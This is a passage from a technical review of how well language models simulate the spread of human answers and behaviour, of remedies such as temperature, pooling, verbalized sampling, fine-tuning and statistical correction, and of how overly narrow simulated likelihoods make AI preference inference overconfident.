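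How much a persona helps depends on the question. On ten questions about people's own support for various policies, GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a quarter of the question-specific differences. On 29 questions outside that policy task, it recovered less than 1%, although people differed about as persistently on those questions. The persona's other facts probably predict political views better than they predict most tastes. For example, someone's party helps predict which taxes they support, but is of very little help in predicting whether they like cilantro.

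### Wider answers that match people less well

Fine-tuning a model on people's answers is one way to increase the spread. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' earlier Twin-2K-500 answers, then had it answer the 19 new studies. Ahn and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original on the same people and questions, with both at temperature 0.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
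|---|---|---|
| Spread, as a share of the human spread | 63% | 93% |
| Question-specific differences recovered, in points of variance | 4.31 | 1.71 |
| Correlation between simulated and human question averages | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Average error in the question averages, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 8.6 | 20.3 |

Choosing between the two models by spread ratio alone would have favored the worse one. The fine-tuned model's answers varied nearly as much as the human answers, but it recovered less than half as much of the difference between individuals as the other model did, and its question averages were further from the human averages.

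This is possible because the spread doesn't depend on who gave which answer. Shuffling the simulated answers to a question among the simulated people would keep the average and the spread the same but remove every link to a real person. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Random sampling adds almost no variation at temperature 0, so the extra variation must have come from differences between the prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers depended more strongly on details that were weak predictors of the person's answer.

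Recovery of question-specific differences in Twin-2K-500 fell even more for a second fine-tuned model, a version of GPT-4.1-mini trained by the dataset's team, dropping from 5.67 points to 0.52.

Neither result proves that fine-tuning must have this effect. The results cover only two models, and Peng and colleagues noticed that theirs followed instructions less well after training. In SocSci210, the benefit of training a model to imitate human answers did not carry over to new experiments. The trained model explained 7.57% of the differences in the experiments it had trained on but only 0.73% in new ones, while GPT-4o-mini, without such training, explained 1.50% and 1.77% respectively.

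### Why good forecasts vary less than outcomes

The strongest objection to all these comparisons of spread is that a good forecast ought to vary less than what it forecasts. Let Y be a person's answer and X everything the forecaster knows about that person. For a given X, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

E[(Y − f)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − f)²

The forecaster can't reduce the first term, but the second falls to 0 when f = E[Y | X], the average answer of everyone who fits the description. By the law of total variance, Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]. The last term is never negative, so Var(E[Y | X]) ≤ Var(Y), and the two are equal only if the description determines the answer completely. The best forecasts therefore usually vary less than the outcomes, and a weather forecaster can say "30% chance of rain" on most days without implying that the weather hardly varies.

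This defense partly applies to a twin at temperature 0, because it gives one answer per person. But that answer is the most probable one, not the average. Two imaginary populations show why this matters. In the first, half the people choose A with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4. In the second, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The table gives the spread ratios for a model that has all these probabilities exactly right.

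| How the model answers | Probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | Probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| States each person's probability of choosing A | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gives each person's more probable choice (temperature 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Draws a choice for each person (temperature 1) | 1 | 1 |

At temperature 0, a model with the correct probabilities for each person can produce the full human spread or none at all, depending on whether people's probabilities fall on both sides of one half. A low spread ratio at temperature 0 is therefore not evidence that the model's probabilities are wrong. This applies to two of the medians that Ahn and colleagues report, 0.63 for Peng and colleagues' studies and 0.49 for SocSci210, although both still correctly describe the answers a researcher would get.

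The excuse doesn't make the twins good forecasters, however. For an ideal forecaster, the spread ratio equals the correlation between forecasts and answers, as it did in the well-being study. At temperature 0, the twins' average correlation with their people was 0.23, so by that standard their spread ratio of 0.63 is too high. If r is the correlation and s the spread ratio, the squared error as a multiple of the human variance, leaving aside errors in the averages, is

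1 + s² − 2rs

With r = 0.23 and s = 0.63, the error is 1.11, compared with 1 for giving everyone the average answer and 0.95 for an ideal forecaster with the same correlation. This estimate is approximate because it combines an average with a median, but it helps explain why the average answer beat the twins. The twins' answers varied too much from person to person to be good forecasts of individuals, given how weakly they correlated with people's real answers.

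A simulated population has a different job, for which each simulated person needs an answer drawn from the whole range that fits the description. If the model's probabilities are right, the total variance of those draws is

E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]) = Var(Y)

The spread ratio is then 1, no matter how little X reveals. A less detailed persona shifts variance from between personas (the second term) to within them (the first), but the total stays the same. If people split 70/30 on a question, the simulated answers should too, even with an empty persona. Missing information about individuals can therefore explain why simulated answers correlate weakly with real ones, but not why the simulated population varies too little.

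The same holds for a likelihood, where X is a hypothesized preference. A conditional mean leaves out Var(Y | X), the variation that the likelihood has to describe. A single answer at temperature 0 is worse, because it amounts to a probability of 1 for one choice and 0 for all the others.

The count of 154 narrow outcomes out of 164 is a fairer test of the twins as a population, because Peng and colleagues sampled those answers at a temperature of 0.7. But any temperature below 1 narrows the answers. When the answers follow a bell curve, sampling at temperature T multiplies the standard deviation by √T, which is 0.84 at a temperature of 0.7. A 70/30 split becomes 77/23, with a spread ratio of 0.92. Even a model with perfect probabilities would therefore have given narrower answers than people on most outcomes, so the count alone can't show how much of the narrowness comes from the model. A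 model's probabilities at a temperature of 1 are better evidence, as in the earlier test where post-trained models had to pick evenly among equally good options.

### Simulated users of a video app

Most of the evidence so far consists of answers to questions. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of what people did. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 users over three months in late 2025 on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people also shop, watch live streams and contact customer service. A model receives a user's profile, part of their history and the current situation, and predicts what they do next, such as whether they like a video, how long they watch it or whether they buy a product.

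Chen and colleagues described each user's behavior by 19 rates, such as how often the user likes or shares something. They measured the distance between the same user's rates at different times, and the distance between two different users' rates. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a number near 0 if users are consistent over time and distinct from each other, and near 1 if a user differs from their own past behavior as much as from another user's.

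The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users. If these distances behave like standard deviations, squaring the ratio gives the share of variance that lies within users, and the rest lies between them. On that assumption, about 92% of the variance in real behavior was between users, compared with only 24% to 51% in the simulations. The simulated users were too similar to one another relative to how much each one varied.

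This ratio measures the balance between heterogeneity and noise, not spread alone, so it can rise because users become more alike or because each becomes less consistent. On this platform, the balance shifted strongly toward noise. The real users may also be unusually distinct. Chen and colleagues sorted users into 200 clusters by behavior and kept the most typical member of each, which yields a more varied group than a random sample would. However, the models worked from the same 200 people's histories, so they had those differences available to reproduce.

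The models did use the histories. Given a user's own history, Qwen3-235B was right 67% of the time when ranking an action the user took against one they didn't, where chance is 50%. It was right 52% of the time with no history and 49% with a different user's history. Longer histories did not reliably help. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100. Three human annotators given the same kind of information scored 56.1 on a sample of the tasks, so people could evidently find more in these records than the models did.

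The conditional-mean argument does little to explain these results. Real users took actions such as liking or buying less than 10% of the time, so a forecaster who always gave the most probable answer would mostly predict no action. But the simulated users acted too often, with models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimating activity by 40% to 60%. In customer service conversations, the simulated users were also more polite than real customers and rarely expressed the strong anger that real customers did.

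## Whether prompting, sampling or training restores the variation

A language model whose simulated people are too much alike may still have learned how much real people differ. Post-training could have made that information hard to draw out, and a better prompt or sampling method might then recover it. If the model never learned how people differ, only data from people can supply the missing information. Changing the temperature, pooling models and using special prompts all rely on what models have already learned, while fine-tuning and statistical correction add human answers.

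### Raising the temperature

Sampling at temperature T is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If post-training has turned a 70/30 split into 97/3, it has raised the odds from 2.33 to 32.3. The temperature that reverses this satisfies

32.3^(1/T) = 2.33, so T = ln 32.3 / ln 2.33 = 4.1

On that question, the spread ratio would return to 1. But a researcher who doesn't know the human answers has to use one temperature for every question. Where people do split 97/3 and the model correctly predicts it, a temperature of 4.1 would wrongly change the split to 70/30. Temperature also can't change which answer is most likely. If the model gives 97% to an answer that only 30% of people choose, a higher temperature brings that share down toward 50% but never below it.

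Raising the temperature harms long answers more than short ones, because the software draws every token at the same temperature. Suppose one token fits the sentence and has a probability of 99.9%, while 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 4.1, the suitable token's probability falls to 0.5%, so the text turns to gibberish within a word or two. A simulated person who reasons before choosing would never reach a sensible choice.

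A researcher could avoid this by applying the high temperature only to the final answer letter, but reasoning often leaves the other letters with almost no probability. In the earlier test where post-trained models had to pick evenly among equally good options, the gap between two options' scores sometimes exceeded 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of 16.5.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* gives a real example of how little variation there may be for a higher temperature to amplify. In the experiment, 108 people read sentences about someone's abilities that contained "only" or "even", such as "only Mike can bake a cake", and rated the person's ability from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.31 for "only" and 2.07 for "even". Llama 3.3 70B rated each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the scale, at a temperature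 of 1. It gave the top rating on all 2,400 "only" trials, so the spread ratio was 0. At least 17% of the human ratings for "only" must have been below 5, because they averaged 4.31 and no rating can be more than 4 points below the top.

The researchers then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the model's ratings hardly changed. This follows from the formula. If a model gives the rating 4 a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rating 5 the rest, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of a 4 to only about 3%. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that simple changes to sampling or prompting also failed to undo the loss of variety in book reviews and computer code.

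### Pooling several models

Another approach is to run different simulated people on different models. This adds variation only if the models' average answers differ. Pooling answers from different set-ups of one model helped in the number-guessing game, where the set-ups clustered on different numbers.

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, ran a much broader test. They used data from 106 people who had one minute to name as many words beginning with F as they could. They simulated each person with 34 models in 45 configurations, counting a model's reasoning settings separately. The prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct words, so the simulated lists should have been as long as the human ones. The table shows some of the 21 configurations that kept closely to the requested length, along with the pool.

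| Source of the 106 lists | Different words | Words on only one list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |
| Pool of models, average | 179 | – |

The lists had nearly the same total length, about 1,790 words, yet even the most varied model used fewer than half as many different words as people did. The personas were short, but missing information about individuals shouldn't reduce variation across the population as a whole.

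Newer models were not consistently more or less varied than older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 226 different words and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, only 74, but GPT-5.2 was more varied than GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. Reasoning reduced variety in all three Claude models tested with and without it, most sharply in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 226 words to 137. But more reasoning increased variety in GPT-5.2, from 139 words at the low setting to 158 at the high one.

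Qiu and colleagues built 1,000 pools by picking one of about 30 configurations at random for each participant. The most varied pool had 214 different words, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. The models mostly used the same words. For an average pair, 74% of the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one, rising to 90% among Anthropic's models. Wu and colleagues also point to evidence that groups of different models can concentrate on a few strategies.

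Word frequency also fell too quickly with popularity rank in the pools, so rare words nearly disappeared from the simulated lists. Among people, the frequency of the word ranked r was roughly proportional to 1/r^0.89, while the exponent for the pools averaged 1.29. On those curves, the tenth most popular word appears 13% as often as the most popular one among people, but only 5% as often in the pools.

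The most human-like model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also did not reproduce which words tend to come from the same person. Qiu and colleagues took 197 words that both people and the model had used, and measured how often each pair appeared on the same list. The rank correlation between the human and simulated results was only 0.22.

A pool of models might do better at choosing between options than at listing words from memory, because the tasks differ. But if each model always makes the same choice, the size of the minority depends on which models the researcher included. If nine models always choose A and one always chooses B, the pool splits 90/10, and adding another model that always chooses B changes the split to 82/18.

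### Asking for the distribution

If a model assigns A a probability of 97% when it answers for one person, but states that 70% of people would choose A, it has learned something about the minority that its individual answers leave out. Comparing stated percentages with token probabilities therefore tests whether the model has information about that minority.

Hu and colleagues made this comparison in SimBench. Their score is based on the total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other:

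score = 100 × [1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, equal shares)]

For a question that splits people 70/30, equal shares are off by 20 percentage points. A prediction of 97/3 is off by 27 points and scores −35, even though it names the right favorite. A prediction of 80/20 scores 50. (SimBench averages the bottom of the fraction over each dataset, because it would be 0 on a question that splits people evenly.)

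In the comparison mentioned earlier, stated percentages scored higher than token probabilities for every post-trained model, and the token probabilities often scored far below 0. Post-trained models have therefore learned more about how people's answers are distributed than their own individual answers show. The failure to pick evenly among options also supports this conclusion, since those models could describe a distribution that they could not sample from.

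However, the stated percentages were still far from the human ones. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, scored 40.8. On average, 19% of its answers would have had to change to match people's, compared with 35% if every option had been given an equal share. The leading models did best on survey questions about opinions and worse on choices, including moral dilemmas and the gambles in choices13k. Letting the models reason first did not help much. GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1, and Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the predicted people too rational. Better prompting can thus recover some of the missing variation, but much of it seems never to have been in the models, at least not in a form they can state.

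The score doesn't separate predictions that are too narrow from predictions that favor the wrong answer. But the post-trained models' errors tended to grow as people disagreed more, which would happen if even the stated percentages were too concentrated.

The percentages were also less accurate for particular groups than for the population as a whole. On questions where groups differ most, asking about one group lowered the scores of the top models by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, and by 9.9 points when the group was defined by religious practice.

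A researcher who wants individual answers can use a random-number generator to draw them from the percentages the language model states. The answers then vary by the right amount if the percentages are right, and the model does not have to behave randomly. But each answer is drawn separately, so the variation is only noise and the simulated people have no lasting preferences. Asking for separate percentages for each persona helps only as far as the persona predicts the answer, and richer personas have so far improved that prediction only modestly.

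Verbalized sampling prompts a model for several possible answers, say five, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the typicality bias they had found in human ratings. In their account, post-training pushes a model toward the most typical reply to the whole prompt. A request for one joke about coffee therefore produces the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a distribution, which can resemble the one the base model learned.

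One test of verbalized sampling had models name a US state. Direct prompts kept producing the same few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten runs, were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompts did and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more.

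The test closest to a real choice simulated a conversation in which one person tries to persuade another to donate money. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations much closer to the human one, and the simulated people resisted and changed their minds more realistically. Some models using it did as well on these dialogues as a model fine-tuned for the task.

This is encouraging for choices, but in the state test the method recovers how often state names appear in text, and people asked to name a state may not follow those frequencies. The prompt can also ask for only those answers whose stated probability is below a threshold, and lower thresholds produce more diversity. A researcher could adjust the threshold until the spread ratio reached 1, but that would require human data as a target and wouldn't show whether the right minority answers had appeared.

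Asking for probabilities may add little when the goal is only to collect many different answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 87.2% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 92.8% without it, while a small Llama model covered 93.8% with it and 92.4% without it. For choices, coverage matters less than accurate probabilities, because any list of answers to a two-option question contains both options.

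### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning can in principle correct both the width and the shape. The usual method minimizes the average of −log Q(y) over human answers y, where Q(y) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If P(y) is the share of people who give it, the average loss is

−Σ P(y) log Q(y)

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the shares a model predicts for each answer equal the human shares. If people split 70/30 on a question, a model that predicts 97/3 has a loss of 1.07 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.61 for one that predicts 70/30, so training on this loss heavily penalizes leaving out the minority. A developer can train on individual answers or on the shares themselves, because the loss averaged over many individual answers to a question equals the loss calculated from the shares. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the loss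 guarantees a match on the training questions, but it doesn't ensure that the model will predict the right minority on a new question.

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and co-authors presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a large collection of data from laboratory experiments. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur and its smaller version, Minitaur, on SimBench, most of which is unlike those experiments. The table compares them with Llama models of the same size.

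| Version of Llama 3.1 | Score, 8 billion parameters | Score, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Psych-101 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| General post-training | −0.2 | 16.6 |

Training on human choices improved predictions at both model sizes, which is evidence that some of what the models learned carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The small model improved more and ended up ahead of the large one. But the absolute scores are low. For broad populations, 31% of Centaur's answers would have to change to match people's, compared with 33.5% for a baseline that gives each possible answer an equal share.

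Hu and colleagues argue that general post-training helps most on questions where people agree, while Centaur's training preserves more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. The table probably understates Centaur's advantage for simulating individuals one answer at a time, because only the post-trained models had the benefit of stating percentages.

More human training data doesn't always produce more variety. *DIAL* (2025) fine-tuned models to play users in conversations. The variety of the models' wording rose as the training set grew from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, then fell as it grew to 160,000, because the models learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones. Fine-tuning still made the simulated users' language much closer to real users' language. Without it, the simulated users were unrealistically compliant.

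Results on new tasks are the main reason for caution about fine-tuning. The fine-tuned digital twins gave more varied responses but matched the individuals they simulated less closely, and the model trained on SocSci210 lost most of its advantage in experiments it had not seen. Fine-tuning therefore looks most useful when the developer already has many human choices from the same kind of situation.

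### Correcting the answers afterwards

A statistical correction leaves the language model unchanged and trains a smaller model to predict human answers from the language model's answers. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026), a neural network predicts a person's answer from numerical summaries of the question and the person's profile, and from the answers that eight language models gave when simulating that person. The network learns from real answers by minimizing the squared error of its predictions.

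The network receives all eight answers because averaging them can discard useful information. Answers of 1 and 5 have the same average as 3 and 3, but people may respond differently to a question on which the models' answers differ. Jiang and Liu prove that an ideal predictor does at least as well with the full set of answers as with only their average. With limited training data, extra inputs can still make predictions worse.

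They tested the method on Twin-2K-500, on the opinion survey OpinionQA and on EEDI, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions for students. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Accuracy is defined as it was for Peng and colleagues' twins, but runs from 0 to 100. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance in points on the answer scale.

| Dataset | Accuracy: GPT-4o alone | Accuracy: network without language models' answers | Accuracy: network with them | Distance from human distribution: GPT-4o / corrected |
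|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 0.354 / 0.336 |
| OpinionQA | 77.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 0.764 / 0.769 |
| EEDI | 88.5 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 0.429 / 0.171 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the human answers. On Twin-2K-500, the network was 5.4 points more accurate than GPT-4o without using any language model's answers, and using them added another 2.7 points. The training data included other people's answers to the same questions and the same people's answers to other questions, so these figures don't measure how well the correction would work on a new question.

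The correction brought the simulated answers much closer to the human distribution only on EEDI. Distance means the least there, because the answer options are labels for different solutions and the human figure is the average option number among students with similar profiles. On the two surveys, OpinionQA and Twin-2K-500, the distance hardly changed. The correction did help to tell people apart on OpinionQA, where the correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.158 to 0.465, but on Twin-2K-500 it rose only from 0.285 to 0.298.

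We shouldn't expect this correction to restore the spread, because it is trained to minimize squared error, and the forecasts that do this best vary less than the answers do. With a correlation of 0.298, ideal forecasts would have a spread ratio of about 0.30. The better the correction minimizes squared error, the closer its spread ratio should come to that figure.

The method did improve predictions of the average answers to questions that weren't in the training data. Given answers from 50 people simulated by GPT-4o, the network reduced the average error from 13.7% of the scale to 6.7% on Twin-2K-500, and from 15.5% to 7.6% on OpinionQA. Adding all the other models' answers reduced the error further to 5.8% on Twin-2K-500 but raised it to 10.2% on OpinionQA.

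Jiang and Liu also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same human answers. On Twin-2K-500, the fine-tuned model matched the person's answer exactly in 53.9% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the correction and 59.7% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The correction had an advantage because it could draw on eight models, several much larger than Qwen3-8B.

A correction has to target the distribution of answers to restore the spread. Jiang and Liu cite work by Leng and co-authors (2024) that reweights simulated answers to match a small human sample. If people split 70/30 between A and B and the simulation splits 97/3, each simulated A gets a weight of 0.7/0.97 = 0.72 and each B a weight of 0.3/0.03 = 10. The weighted shares then match the human shares exactly. But if the simulation contains no B answers, reweighting cannot add any. It also makes the results depend heavily on the few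 simulated people who choose B. Out of 1,000 simulated people, those 30 would carry 30% of the total weight, and the weighted sample would be only as precise as an unweighted one of about 285.

All of these corrections require data on how people in the population of interest answered questions similar to the new ones. Preference inference requires more, because the modeler can correct a likelihood only with choices by people whose preferences are already known. Ghosal and colleagues used such choices to measure β.

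In the table below, width means the spread ratio, shape means the share of people who give each answer, and the last column concerns whether each simulated person answers like the real person being simulated.

| Remedy | Width | Shape | Match to particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Only if minority answers keep enough probability; failed on the "only" sentences | Only if the model already ranks the answers correctly | No; it adds only noise |
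| Several models together | Nearly restored in the number-guessing game; not in word lists | Too few rare answers in word lists | No; the choice of model for each person is random |
| Drawing from stated percentages | Restored if the percentages are right | Better than token probabilities, but far from human | Only as far as the persona predicts the answer |
| Verbalized sampling | About two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing | Much closer to human for donations | No gain expected without more information about the person |
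| Fine-tuning on human answers | 93% of the human spread in digital twins, up from 63% | Better with Centaur, but still far from human | Worse in the fine-tuned digital twins |
| Correction trained on squared error | Not expected, because predictions move toward averages | Little change on two surveys | Clearly better on one survey, barely on the other |
| Reweighting to human shares | Restored if every answer occurs in the simulation | Restored on the questions used for weighting | No; it changes only how much each answer counts |

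## Why a narrow model makes inferred preferences overconfident

None of these remedies reliably restores the missing variation, so a program that infers preferences with a language model will often use a likelihood that is too narrow. A person who prefers B may choose A by mistake. If the likelihood assigns almost no probability to such mistakes, the program will treat one choice as near proof of what the person wants.

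### Reading a likelihood from a language model

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, showed how a language model can supply the likelihood. They wrote 600 two-option questions about people searching a simulated apartment. In one of them, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another cabinet. She could have picked up the glass, so she is more likely to be looking for a cupcake. Their method reaches such answers in four steps:

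1. Software converts the video and text into a list of where things are and what Emily did.
2. For a supposed goal, such as the cupcake, it works out where Emily might believe the cupcake is, given what she has seen so far.
3. It puts the scene, the goal and the belief into a prompt, and reads off the probability that the language model gives to Emily's actual next action.
4. It repeats this for each action and each goal, multiplies the probabilities, and applies Bayes' rule.

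With two possible goals, and leaving out a term for questions about beliefs, the calculation is

P(goal 1 | actions) / P(goal 2 | actions) = [P(goal 1) / P(goal 2)] × Π [P(action | goal 1, belief) / P(action | goal 2, belief)]

This is the earlier calculation for Alice and the trophies, except that a language model replaces the planner and its β. With a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 supplying the probabilities, the method answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, which answered directly, got 44.0% right, and people got 93.0% of a sample right.

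These scores do not measure confidence, because an answer counts as correct whether the method gives it a probability of 0.51 or 0.9999. However, Jin and colleagues say that the action probabilities are sometimes inaccurate because the language model fails to plan.

Later methods rely more heavily on language models. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model also proposes the possible goals and beliefs and estimates every conditional probability in the calculation. *Who Knows What* (2026) calls such estimates "surrogate scores" because it derives its own from the probability of a two-way response, such as yes or no. The likelihoods of all the actions open to Emily must add up to 1, but a model that answers yes or no about each action separately could give 0.9 each to the fridge and the cabinet.

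Estimating a likelihood from repeated runs can also produce probabilities of zero. If 20 simulated people who prefer A all choose A, the estimated probability that such a person chooses B is 0, and a single choice of B permanently rules out a preference for A. If the simulated people who prefer B all choose B, a real person who chooses each option once rules out both preferences, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. A common fix adds one imaginary answer of each kind, which makes the probability of B in the first case 1/22, or about 0.045. With 1,000 unanimous runs it would be about 0.001, so the learner's confidence would depend on how many runs the researcher used.

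### One choice that counts as four

Suppose a person chooses the option they prefer 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, while the model puts that figure at 97%. The learner starts out thinking that a preference for A and a preference for B are equally likely. If the person has chosen A n more times than B, the odds that they prefer A are

- with the true model: (0.70 / 0.30)ⁿ = 2.33ⁿ
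- with the narrow model: (0.97 / 0.03)ⁿ = 32.3ⁿ

| Choices so far | Probability of preferring A, true model | Probability of preferring A, narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| A, A, A | 0.927 | 0.99997 |
| Three A and two B | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Since 32.3 is 2.33 to the power 4.1, the narrow model gives each choice the weight of about four.

In 16.3% of cases, at least three of a person's five choices go against their true preference (13.2% with three wrong choices, 2.8% with four and 0.2% with five). The learner with the narrow model is then at least 97% sure of the wrong answer. With the true model, it would be 70% sure in the most common of these cases, a three-to-two split. That confidence is correct because the majority matches the true preference in 70% of three-to-two splits.

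The harm is clearest for an assistant that acts without asking once it is 95% sure. With the narrow model, it acts after the first choice and is wrong 30% of the time. With the true model, it waits until one option is four choices ahead, which takes about nine choices on average, and is wrong 3.3% of the time.

More evidence reduces the harm. After 25 choices, the majority goes against the true preference in fewer than 2% of cases. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage when a program has seen only a few choices, which is also when a ready-made model of people is most useful. All of these figures are calculated from the example's assumptions, not measured.

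### What happens to the true preference after a mistake

Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general result for the Boltzmann-rational model. Let r* be the person's true reward, which assigns a value to each option, let c be the option they chose, and let c* be a better one. Then

P(c | r*, β) ≤ exp(−β [r*(c*) − r*(c)])

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums a term for every option. Keeping only the term for c* makes the denominator smaller and the fraction larger, which gives the upper limit on the right. After a mistake, this limit on the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that loses one unit of reward, the limit is 0.43 at β = 0.85 and 0.031 at β = 3.48. The actual likelihoods are 0.30 and 0.03.

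With three or more options, the likelihood of a suboptimal choice can rise before it falls as β increases. If the options are worth 10, 9 and 0 and the person takes the one worth 9, its probability is 0.33 at β = 0, 0.38 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 3. The likelihood always falls exponentially once β is large enough, because a person with a very high β would almost never take the second-best option.

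A narrow model can change which preference looks most likely, as well as how sure the learner is. Suppose someone buys coffee five times. If they care about taste, four purchases were better than the alternative by 2 units and one was worse by 2 units. If they care slightly about packaging, all five were better by 0.1 units. Before seeing the purchases, the learner considers both explanations equally likely. At β = 0.85, the probability that the person cares about taste is 0.67. At β = 3.48, the probability that they care about packaging is 0.99, because the one worse purchase counts against taste more than the four better ones count for it.

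Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β in simulated grid worlds, where the colors of the squares determine the reward. The learner chose among 1,000 possible rewards after five pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or signals telling a robot when to stop. The researchers compared three ways of setting β: leaving it at 1, using the true value, and fitting it to earlier feedback from the same simulated person on four known rewards. When the person made many mistakes, the fitted β worked much better than β = 1 and about as well as the true value.

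They also ran a small study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

A learner that picked its own questions gained the most, because β also affects which questions seem worth asking. In the simulations, a very error-prone person revealed more through comparisons than through demonstrations, since a demonstration gives the person far more ways to make a mistake. A learner that overestimates β underestimates how error-prone the person is, so it may keep asking for demonstrations anyway.

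### Why it is safer to assume too little rationality

In the simulations, setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high, and Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. They argue that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a best-fitting explanation at any finite β, so a low β does no harm.

Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim does not hold in general. If the candidates are "prefers A by one unit" and "prefers A by three units", a choice of A always fits the larger preference better, even if the smaller one is true. The claim does hold when the candidates are mirror images, such as "prefers A by one unit" and "prefers B by one unit". Any β above 0 then makes the same candidate more likely.

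A low β can also make an assistant slow to act, a drawback that these experiments could hardly detect. Ghosal and colleagues measured how much reward the learner lost by acting on its average guess after a fixed amount of feedback, so they did not penalize hesitation. Suppose the assistant that waits to be 95% sure assumes that people choose what they prefer only 55% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. It would wait until one option was 15 choices ahead, which takes about 37 choices on average, instead of nine with the correct figure. It would almost never be wrong, but it might be too slow to be useful.

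### When a higher β lowers confidence

Ghosal and colleagues also claim that the learner always becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. They measure confidence by the entropy of the learner's beliefs, which is highest when all candidates are equally likely. The claim fails when every candidate ranks the chosen option first.

At β = 0, people choose at random, so a choice reveals nothing about their preferences. As β goes to infinity, people always choose the best option. If A is the best option under every candidate, then every candidate gives a choice of A a probability of 1, and the choice again reveals nothing. The learner's beliefs stay the same in both cases, and it can become more confident only at values of β in between. The proof by Ghosal and colleagues covers the second case by showing that the probability of a candidate that ranks A highest becomes proportional to its prior.

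The table shows the learner's belief after a single choice of A, starting from 0.5.

| Assumed β | Prefers A by 1, when the alternative is B by 1 | Prefers A by 3, when the alternative is A by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 3.48 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0.50 |

A narrow model therefore makes the learner overconfident about which option a person prefers, but it can leave the learner with almost no information about how strongly they prefer it. In choices like these, only mistakes and hesitation reveal the strength of a preference, and the narrow model predicts hardly any of either. An assistant needs to know that strength to decide whether the preferred option is worth a higher price.

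### How much error in the model is tolerable

No model of people is perfect, so reward learning would be hopeless if small errors always ruined it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that under certain assumptions they do not. They study methods that return the single best-fitting reward. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ for the inferred ones, then

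E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(person ‖ model)]

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's, as in the formula for post-training. Halving it halves the largest squared error the theorem allows. The constant c comes from the main assumption, strong log-concavity, which requires the log-likelihood to have a single peak and curve downward everywhere by at least a certain amount. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

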